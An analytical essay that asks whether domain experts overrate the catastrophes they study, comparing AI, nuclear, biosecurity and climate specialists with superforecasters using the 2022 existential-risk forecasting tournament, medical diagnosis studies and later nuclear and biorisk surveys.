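# Do experts overrate the catastrophe they study? Nuclear, biosecurity, climate and AI specialists compared

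## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Global catastrophic risks are events that could kill a large part of humanity or end it, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change, or AI systems that escape human control. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate how likely they are, so the estimates come mostly from asking people. Researchers usually ask specialists, such as arms-control scholars about nuclear war, biosecurity researchers about pandemics, and AI researchers about AI. Charities, philosophers and some governments use the answers to decide which risk to prioritize. AI often ranks first among possible causes of human extinction.

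The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its lead author, the economist Ezra Karger, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that between 80 and 100 specialists took part, along with about 100 "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions such as foreign elections or the price of gold. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about the long-run threat from AI. Neither group changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion.

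Sceptics of AI risk attribute specialists' worry to recruitment and money. They argue that people who already fear AI go to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced systems from doing serious harm, and then draw salaries that would be hard to justify if the danger were small. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument about money in a June 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, writing that AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". He compared them to the "Bootleggers" who profited from American Prohibition, as distinct from the "Baptists" who sincerely wanted alcohol banned. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes the argument about recruitment, without the hostility, in discussing a survey of AI safety and governance staff. The respondents had chosen their careers because the problem already concerned them, and on average they were more worried than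 the AI researchers in earlier surveys.

Defenders reply that the accusation fits any field. In a 2023 online argument about superforecasters' low AI numbers, one commenter saw a giant incentive for safety workers to inflate the danger. Another answered that an explanation this easy to vary explains very little. The same reasoning gives AI developers a motive to play the danger down, and it applies equally to nuclear war or climate change. Recruitment could also skew both groups, since good forecasters who came to fear AI might have left forecasting to work on AI safety, leaving the calmer ones behind.

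This symmetry reply works well against someone who discounts only AI specialists. But if the accusation is sound in every field, then every field's estimates are too high, and the reply doesn't make AI specialists any more credible. The accusation can also sound equally plausible about two professions without both exaggerating by the same amount.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case for a discount looks like this:

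1. Specialists give their own hazard a higher probability than outsiders give it.
2. The excess is error. It does not come from knowing more.
3. The error is about the same size in every field, so that one number would correct them all.

There are two rival conclusions: that AI loses its first place in the ranking, or that every ranking of hazards built on expert opinion is weaker than it looks, and equally so. Both require that specialists give higher estimates and that the excess is error, but only the second assumes that the excess is the same size in every field. If specialists in every field exaggerate by the same factor, correcting for it lowers all the estimates without changing their order. AI loses first place only if AI specialists exaggerate more than the others do, by a margin larger than AI's lead.

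How large that margin must be depends on the list. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives "weakly-endorsed" personal probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100, including 50% for AI, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.3% for nuclear war. Dividing every figure by ten leaves AI at fifty times the pandemic figure, and dividing only the AI figure by ten still leaves AI first, at 5%. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates put AI at only about three times the risk of engineered pandemics, so a modest difference in how much the two fields overestimate their risks would be enough to change the order.

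If the experts' higher estimates reflect knowledge, neither conclusion follows, and the outsiders should revise theirs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more radical position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that such probabilities are speculation presented as numbers. If they are right, correcting the estimates is pointless because there is no reliable figure to correct.

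### The terms

In this debate, "bias" tends to mean several different things, and most of the confusion comes from switching between them. To separate them, suppose volcanologists put the chance of a civilisation-ending eruption this century at 4%, and outsiders put it at 1%.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | A specialist answering about their own field | A volcanologist on eruptions |
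| Non-domain expert | A specialist answering about another field | The same volcanologist on nuclear war |
| Superforecaster | A generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts | Someone who did unusually well for two years at calling foreign elections |
| Own-field gap | The probability specialists give their own hazard, divided by the probability outsiders give it | 4% ÷ 1% = 4 |
| General pessimism | A person's tendency to give high probabilities to all catastrophes | The volcanologists also give double the outsiders' figures for war, plague and AI |
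| Own-field effect | The part of the gap left after allowing for general pessimism | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Overrating | Giving a probability higher than the evidence warrants | Saying 4% where the geological record supports 0.5% |
| Inflation factor | The number by which to divide a specialist estimate to remove overrating | 4% ÷ 0.5% = 8 |
| Selection effect | A difference between groups that comes from who joined them, not from what members learned | Anxious students choose volcanology |
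| Catastrophe | In the 2022 tournament, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | A war that kills 900 million people in a year |
| Extinction | In the 2022 tournament, a fall in world population below 5,000 | A pandemic that leaves 3,000 people alive |
| Risk budget | A published list that divides total catastrophic or existential risk among hazards | AI 50%, engineered pandemic 1%, nuclear war 0.3% |

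*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the tournament it organised, lists among its main findings that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Part of any own-field gap may therefore reflect general pessimism rather than the field itself. To distinguish the two, we also need each specialist's estimates for hazards outside their field.

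A well-known example of a selection effect comes from philosophy. Most philosophers are atheists, but 69.5% of philosophers of religion accept or lean toward theism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* These specialists know the arguments for God best, but believers may also be more likely to enter the field. The essay accepts that this objection has some merit, and adds that some philosophers came to theism through their studies. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* draws the same comparison for surveys of AI safety staff. When many people in a field agreed with its prevailing view before they entered, they may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

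### Why a gap is not yet a bias

A layperson looks at a patient and estimates a 5% chance of heart disease, while a cardiologist who has read the same patient's electrocardiogram estimates 40%. The own-field gap is the expert's estimate divided by the layperson's, which here is 8. If 40 in every 100 such patients turn out to have heart disease, the cardiologist's knowledge explains the whole gap.

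The general relation takes one line:

own-field gap = inflation factor × (warranted probability ÷ outsiders' probability)

The gap equals the inflation factor only when the outsiders are right. In the volcano example the gap was 4 and the inflation factor 8, because the outsiders were too high as well. If the evidence had warranted 4%, the gap would still have been 4, but the inflation factor would have been 1. Both groups would have been too low if it had warranted 8%. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the same warning about the tournament, that the two groups' estimates might both be too high or both too low.

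Medicine is useful here because someone can check the answers. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave 553 American primary-care practitioners short descriptions of patients and asked how likely each disease was. They then compared the answers with ranges that an expert panel had drawn from published studies. These are the estimates before any test result, with the inflation factor that each pair of numbers implies:

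| Disease in the scenario | Range the evidence supports | Practitioners' median | Implied inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | about 2 to 3 |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4% | 10% | about 2 to 10 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | about 17 to 25 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | at least 20 |

This is overrating in the strict sense, and the study established it without asking any laypeople. Trained people can therefore give numbers well above the evidence on matters they deal with every week. Seniority helped only sometimes. Fully qualified physicians came closer than residents on the heart case (5% against 10%) but did slightly worse on pneumonia.

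The last column also bears on the premise of equal inflation. The same people, answering the same questionnaire, inflated probabilities by a factor of about 2 to 20 or more, and by the most where the disease was rarest. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a study of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found more extreme inflation. The median estimate was 10% for breast cancer, where the evidence supported 0.2%, and 5% for cervical cancer, where it supported 0.01%, so the cervical cancer estimate was 500 times too high. The doctors seem reluctant to go much below 5%, however rare the disease. If catastrophe specialists share that habit, fields with rarer disasters will exaggerate more, even if nobody in them has a motive to. That is a guess from one profession to another, but it gives a reason to doubt equal inflation that doesn't depend on salaries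 or recruitment.

Experts may also report high probabilities because they are accounting for how bad the outcome would be, not because they miscalculated. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that doctors may include the harm of a missed diagnosis in the probability they report. A doctor who says 10% may mean "likely enough that I would not send her home". Someone who studies nuclear war could easily do the same.

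For AI, there is some evidence that knowledge and worry go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Learning the arguments may make people worry or, just as plausibly, worried people may seek out the arguments. We can't tell which from a survey taken at a single point in time.

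Nobody can settle the matter by looking up the answer, as Morgan and colleagues did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback", which understates the problem for extinction. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and the true chance is one in a billion, the event will almost certainly not happen, and its absence will do little to show who was closer. Shorter-range questions do resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters have so far underestimated AI progress more than the specialists have, but forecasting benchmark scores is quite different from forecasting extinction.

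### Which outsiders, and which outcome

An own-field gap depends on the outsiders' estimates as well as the specialists'. The outsiders are usually superforecasters, chosen for their track record, although that record covers questions that resolved within a year or two. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join the extinction tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Those who took part may therefore be more worried than superforecasters in general, and the usual gap may be too small. The most alarmed specialists may also have stayed out because they were too busy working on the danger to spend 50 hours forecasting it. This concerned Karger less, because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys.

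Experts can also be compared with specialists from other fields. A nuclear scholar asked about AI also studies disasters, so comparing that scholar's estimate with an AI specialist's removes much of the general pessimism and comes closer to measuring the own-field effect. The comparison is less useful for testing whether people who study disasters are too pessimistic as a group.

The public's estimates are the least stable point of comparison. In the tournament's companion survey, ordinary respondents put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. The researchers then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, and the median dropped to one in 30 million. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% gives an own-field gap of 1.5 against the first answer and 900,000 against the second. When the researchers later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several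 respondents picked the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and taken the number from the list.

The gap between experts and outsiders depends as much on the outcome being forecast as on who the outsiders are. A catastrophe in the tournament's sense would kill some 800 million people and could leave more than seven billion alive, while extinction leaves fewer than 5,000. A hazard can be a plausible cause of the first and a very unlikely cause of the second, which is how many people see climate change. Across all hazards together, the tournament's experts gave about six times the superforecasters' figure for extinction but only about twice their figure for catastrophe. Comparing AI specialists' gap on extinction with nuclear specialists' gap on catastrophe could therefore make AI specialists look three times as prone to exaggerate, even if the two professions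 behaved identically. Other studies set the threshold for a catastrophe differently, some at ten million deaths, a toll that the destruction of a few large cities could reach.

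## What the 2022 forecasting tournament found, hazard by hazard

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast both catastrophe and extinction, using the same definitions for every hazard, so gaps can be compared across fields. The results appeared in a long report in July 2023, and Karger and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert and in which field, and a third person settled disagreements. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, puts the number of AI specialists at 32. Another 15 experts studied existential risk in general, and there were between 9 and 14 each from nuclear policy, biosecurity and climate research. The tournament had no question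 on the probability of a climate catastrophe, so the climate specialists' forecasts are useful here only as outsiders' views on the other fields.

Everyone first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups to debate. Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, after which people submitted individual forecasts again. Each group also wrote up its best arguments for high and low answers. The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate future dangers from biotechnology. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers tried giving bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

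The organisers asked about the worst pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament, because they worried that a written debate about how to kill a tenth of humanity with a pathogen might give someone ideas for an attack. The pathogen figures therefore come from people who never debated those questions directly.

### The medians

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the experts are specialists in that hazard, and the last column is the own-field gap.

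| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | about 1% | 0.01% | about 100 |
| Extinction, non-human causes | about 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
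| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe, non-human causes | 0.09% | 0.05% | 1.8 |

The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of its nuclear questions, and the AI extinction figures come from Mandel. The other catastrophe medians appear in a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). The post puts the pathogen gap at about seven to one, though 3% is less than four times 0.8%. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the organisers, gives extinction figures of 1.01% and 0.012% for engineered and natural pathogens together. These fit the table and imply that nearly all of the specialists' worry is about engineered pathogens.

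Specialists gave higher figures than superforecasters for all three human-made hazards, so the sceptics' first premise holds for that comparison. It fails for nuclear weapons when specialists are compared with the public. The 478 people who answered the nuclear questions in the companion survey put catastrophe at 10% and extinction at 2%, both above the nuclear specialists' medians, although the public's answers to such questions are fragile.

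Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differ by factors of 2 to about 100. For extinction, though, the factor is almost the same for AI and nuclear specialists. Anyone who divides the AI specialists' 3% by eight because superforecasters disagree has the same reason to divide the nuclear specialists' 0.55% by seven.

This near-equality is easy to miss because the Forecasting Research Institute measured the gaps in percentage points, and so reported that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. On extinction, AI specialists and superforecasters differ by 2.6 points, and nuclear specialists and superforecasters by only half a point. Mandel points out that the gap is bigger for AI largely because both groups think AI is more dangerous to begin with. An eightfold disagreement amounts to many points when the event is likely, but only a fraction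 of a point when it is rare. Ratios are the right measure here because an inflation factor is itself a ratio.

### Where the disagreement lies

Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of the probability that group assigns to extinction if a catastrophe occurs. The estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

| Hazard | Specialists | Superforecasters |
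|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 7% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 33% | 1% |

Specialists and superforecasters had similar views of how an AI catastrophe would end, but disagreed about how likely one was. The pattern was closer to the reverse for nuclear weapons. Specialists gave a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity only twice the probability that superforecasters did, but they thought it far more likely that such a war could kill nearly everyone.

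The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that the nuclear disagreement is about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. They disagreed about whether soot from volcanoes is a good guide to soot from cities, and about how much the effect depends on the number of weapons, their targets and the season. Forecasters who thought extinction unlikely also argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to bomb remote Pacific islands.

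One team wrote that most nuclear winter research seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, but it couldn't tell whether their campaigning had shaped their models or their results had led them to campaign. AI specialists usually face this suspicion of motivated alarm, but here it concerns the question on which nuclear specialists and superforecasters differ most.

The pathogen result is stranger, because the two groups disagreed a hundredfold about extinction but gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, according to Williams. The main tournament asked about these routes, which included laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons by states or terrorists, separately from the surveys on mass death. So large a disagreement about extinction ought to produce different answers about at least some of the routes. Williams suggests that one group or both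 may not have connected their overall figure to the routes. If so, the extinction gap partly reflects inconsistent forecasts. The experts may also have had in mind routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. In that case, part of the biosecurity gap reflects disagreement about AI.

### A hazard that nobody in the tournament studied

Asteroids and supervolcanoes serve as a control because nobody joined the tournament as a specialist in them, so no expert's career or reputation depended on the answer. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from these hazards at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. If the experts simply gave high numbers for every hazard, their estimate would have been well above the superforecasters' here too.

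Some of that agreement probably comes from the record of past events. Asteroids leave craters and eruptions leave ash, so forecasters can start from roughly the same long-run frequency. The nuclear record is less firm. Most forecasters counted no past nuclear catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to meet the definition. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons instead, which gives one or two in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change the answer tenfold or more. The experts' extra worry appears where the record is thin, which is where special knowledge would help most but bias could also do the most to distort a forecast.

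The control is less clear-cut for catastrophe, where the experts gave 0.09% and the superforecasters 0.05%, a ratio of 1.8. The absolute difference is only four in ten thousand, but the nuclear specialists' ratio for catastrophe is only 2.0. Proportionally, they were only slightly further from the superforecasters on their own subject than experts in general were on asteroids.

### Separating the field from the pessimism

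A simple model makes the comparison more exact:

log p = hazard + group + own-field term

In this equation, p is the median probability that a group gives to a hazard. The hazard term measures how dangerous everyone thinks the hazard is, and the group term measures how pessimistic the group is about all hazards. The own-field term is zero unless the group is answering about its own subject. The equation uses a logarithm because pessimism multiplies probabilities, so a group that doubles every probability has the same group term for rare and common hazards.

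Take nuclear extinction. Subtracting the superforecasters' equation from the nuclear specialists' removes the hazard term and leaves the difference in pessimism plus the own-field term. Doing the same with experts from other fields leaves only the difference in pessimism, because nuclear war is not their field either. Turned back from logarithms into ordinary ratios, this gives:

own-field gap = general pessimism × own-field effect

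The experts from other fields put nuclear extinction at 0.19%, which is 2.6 times the superforecasters' figure. The nuclear specialists' 0.55% is 2.9 times that. Before rounding, the two multiply to the gap of 7.4. The organisers published nuclear medians for three dates, and Mandel reports that experts from other fields put extinction from AI at 2%, so the same sum works for these forecasts:

| Forecast | Own-field gap | General pessimism | Own-field effect |
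|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2030 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2050 | 12 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Nuclear specialists gave the same probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 as other experts did, and lower probabilities for the earlier dates. Their specialty therefore doesn't explain why they were more pessimistic than superforecasters.

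There does seem to be an effect for nuclear extinction, a factor of between about 1.7 and 2.9, but the nuclear specialists were not the most worried people in the tournament. They put the probability at 0.55%, while experts on existential risk in general put it at 0.7%.

The AI row weakens the case for discounting AI specialists alone. Experts from other fields were already at 2%, so working on AI doesn't explain most of the gap between 0.38% and 3%. On a logarithmic scale, general pessimism accounts for about four fifths of the AI gap and a little under half of the nuclear one. The own-field effect is smaller for AI specialists, at 1.5 against 2.9 for nuclear specialists. That ordering is uncertain because only 13 nuclear specialists answered, and their median could shift a good deal if two or three of them changed their minds.

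Another problem is that the model assumes a group's pessimism is the same for every hazard. The experts' pessimism comes out at 5.3 for extinction from AI, 2.6 from nuclear weapons and about 1 from non-human causes. Some of this variation could come from who answered, since the AI specialists count among the "other experts" on nuclear war but not on AI. But the pattern also suggests that experts across fields shared a particular worry about AI. Comparing AI specialists with the other experts cancels out that shared worry, so if the worry is mistaken, 1.5 is too low an estimate of how much it affects AI specialists.

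Using the non-human hazards as the baseline avoids this problem. The experts' estimates of non-human catastrophe were 1.8 times the superforecasters', so dividing each catastrophe gap by 1.8 leaves own-field effects of 1.1 for nuclear weapons, 2.1 for engineered pathogens and 3.1 for AI, and the AI specialists now stand out. For extinction, the baseline is about 1, so there is no general pessimism to remove and the gaps stay at about 7, 8 and 100 respectively. This baseline has the opposite weakness, because it attributes any pessimism beyond that shown about non-human hazards to the experts' own field, even when experts in every other field share it.

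The tournament doesn't settle whether AI specialists have the larger own-field effect. The answer depends on whether the right comparison is with other people who study disasters or with a disaster that none of the participants studied.

Individual participants' answers would give a better test than group medians. People who gave higher estimates for one hazard tended to give higher estimates for others, which suggests that pessimism is partly a personal trait. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the trait may be a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Such a belief isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who thinks governments handle crises badly has a reason to raise all their estimates, and may be right about governments.

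### Who the experts were

The experts' shared worry about AI most likely comes from how the organisers recruited them. They advertised to organisations working on existential risk, as well as to university departments and laboratories. They also posted on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI and pandemics as priorities. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If a nuclear scholar and an AI researcher both came through that community, their views on AI are not independent evidence.

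How participants were recruited matters most for the pathogen figures. Fourteen people counted as biosecurity experts, and Williams lists eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and a professor among them, with some people in more than one role. A reader asked whether such a group would be more alarmed than the field it came from, and the organisers said they expected so. They guessed that people attending the Global Health Security Conference, a gathering of the wider profession, would be less concerned about extinction.

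Only seven of the fourteen biosecurity specialists answered the final survey, which supplied the extinction figures. Their median, used to calculate the hundredfold gap, is therefore one person's estimate, the fourth highest of the seven. The gap is too large to ignore, but the sample is too small to conclude that biosecurity specialists overstate the risk by a factor of 100.

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that months of forecasting is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd thing for a working scientist to agree to. The scientists who do agree may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could end this century. The reader proposed adding a control group of academics with no connection to existential risk,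 to show how much of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from the kind of person who signs up. Without that group, the tournament is better evidence about these 80 experts than about their professions.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Specialists and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much in four months of discussion. The superforecasters should have learned something from the specialists if the specialists knew more, and should have persuaded some of them to lower their estimates if they were exaggerating.

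Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that participants changed their forecasts so little, if they were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where the embarrassment of being wrong was decades off. As some evidence for this, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. That pattern is consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with a sincere belief that AI will look ordinary for years and become dangerous later. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts either, so failing to update doesn't by itself show which side was wrong.

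Participants gave a more mundane explanation. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then usually waiting more than a week for a response, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. This participant knew most of their dozen teammates only by anonymous usernames. Another fondly remembered changing their mind in conversation but couldn't recall doing so in a comment thread.

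The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were very concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups barely converged over the eight weeks, although Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely came to understand one another's arguments.

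The two groups also did not expect events to bring their forecasts together soon. The organisers asked how each group would revise its forecast if various things happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the most useful single question they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

The project found agreement about the longer run. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would surpass humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' in the question about 2100 but only about 1.3 times theirs here, although the two ratios are not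 strictly comparable because this question covers a broader set of outcomes. Much of what looks like a dispute over whether AI is dangerous is a dispute over when, which appears as a difference in risk in a tournament whose forecasts end at 2100.

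## Later forecasts from nuclear and biosecurity specialists

The 2022 tournament had only about a dozen specialists in each of these fields, and many of its experts had links to effective altruism. The Forecasting Research Institute has since run larger surveys aimed at the professions themselves, one on nuclear war in 2024 and one on epidemics in 2025. Nuclear specialists again gave higher probabilities than superforecasters, but biosecurity specialists mostly didn't.

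### A hundred and ten nuclear specialists

The Institute ran the nuclear survey with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked for participants through professional networks, staff pages and the author lists of reports. To avoid recruiting from a single circle of friends, they asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. They emailed 514 specialists directly. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience (five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree), and 110 completed the first survey.

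The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The own-field gap is 5 against superforecasters and 0.5 against the public. As in 2022, the first premise holds for nuclear specialists when they are compared with superforecasters but not when they are compared with the public.

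The specialists disagreed widely. At least a quarter of them gave 1% or less, no more than the typical superforecaster gave. Williams and colleagues also asked all participants to guess the experts' median. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate had a median of 25% for their own forecasts of the catastrophe, while the other two groups had medians of 2% and 0.5%. The overall figure of 5% therefore depends a lot on a fairly alarmed minority.

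Superforecasters guessed the experts' median more accurately than the experts did, so they probably knew roughly how worried the specialists were and still stayed at 1%. Doctrine doesn't explain the difference either, since the two groups gave similar answers about whether deterrence is fragile, whether one nuclear strike would lead to more, and whether total disarmament is a sensible goal.

The answers about particular events by 2030 give a better idea of where those numbers come from:

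| Event by 2030 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| A state launches after a false alarm | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
| A non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills over 500 in a year | 20% | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| A state deliberately uses a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
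| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

Specialists' forecasts were not always higher. The ratio varies a hundredfold within one profession, which makes it hard to correct a whole field's forecasts with a single inflation factor.

The specialists' median was 1% or 1.3% for all five of the rarest events, while the superforecasters' medians for the same events ranged from 0.05% to 5%. Many specialists may have used 1% to mean "very unlikely", much as the doctors who overestimated rare diseases seemed to use 5%, though some specialists gave much smaller numbers. This habit would make the gap widest for the events superforecasters consider rarest, even if nobody had a motive to exaggerate. Specialists' detailed knowledge of past false alarms and accidents could also explain some of the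 gap, but it's harder to see what knowledge would lead them to rate an accidental explosion exactly as likely as a new nuclear state.

The superforecasters' own answers are an uncertain benchmark. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. A median of 41 people's estimates is more stable than any single estimate, but a fivefold gap between two groups is small compared with that spread.

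The specialist sample has its own weaknesses. At most about one in five of the people contacted took part, and participants spent a median of seven and a half hours on the two surveys. Most came from universities and think tanks. Few had worked in government, and very few came from Russia, China or the Koreas. Specialists in government tended to give lower forecasts and those in advocacy groups higher ones, although these differences could be due to chance. A sample with more officials might have given a forecast somewhat below 5%, but the forecast would have had to fall a long way to reach 1%. The evidence for a gap with superforecasters is therefore stronger than it was when it came from a dozen people.

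### Ten million deaths or 800 million

The 5% is not comparable with the tournament's figures for nuclear catastrophe, because the tournament's threshold of about 800 million deaths is 80 times the toll in the later survey. The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million inhabitants, so even a war that killed all of them would not reach the tournament's threshold unless famine or further fighting killed hundreds of millions of people elsewhere.

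The probabilities are closer together than one would expect. In 2022 the specialists gave the larger disaster, 800 million deaths, a 3.4% chance of happening by 2050, and the superforecasters gave it 1.8%. Over the years each forecast covers, the specialists' figures average about 0.12% a year for 800 million deaths and 0.25% a year for 10 million. The superforecasters' figures average about 0.06% and 0.05%.

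Together, the specialists' answers imply that about half of all nuclear wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 specialists' view that the danger was spread fairly evenly over five conflicts, including those on the Korean Peninsula and between Israel and Iran. The superforecasters' answers imply that a war killing 800 million people is slightly more likely than one killing 10 million. No single person could coherently believe that, because any war that kills 800 million people has also killed 10 million.

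The same people did not necessarily give both forecasts, since the organisers recruited the two panels separately. The tournament also opened a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when a great-power war may have seemed closer. But an 80-fold difference in the death toll should have changed the estimates more than it did. The most likely explanation is that many forecasters estimate the chance of a nuclear war in general and barely adjust for the stated number of deaths.

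The pathogen forecasts from 2022 suggest that people do better when one exercise asks about several death tolls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the tournament's median probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25% among specialists and 4% among superforecasters. For a pathogen that kills 10%, the specialists' median was lower by a factor of 3.4 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 5. No one knows whether those reductions are the right size, but both groups clearly distinguished between the two death tolls.

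Williams and colleagues asked about only one death toll, so their survey can't show how the same nuclear specialists would have answered at 800 million. The gap was fivefold in 2024, compared with about twofold for catastrophe in 2022. If people were in effect answering "will there be a nuclear war?" both times, the two gaps measure much the same thing despite the apparent large increase, and the earlier one came from 12 specialists.

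Insensitivity to scale also makes estimates less accurate for larger catastrophes. A forecaster whose probability hardly falls as the death toll rises could be about right for 10 million deaths, much too high for 800 million, and even further off for extinction.

### Biosecurity specialists and AI

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked about a much smaller disaster. In this survey, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They also estimated how that likelihood would change if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had acquired particular biological skills.

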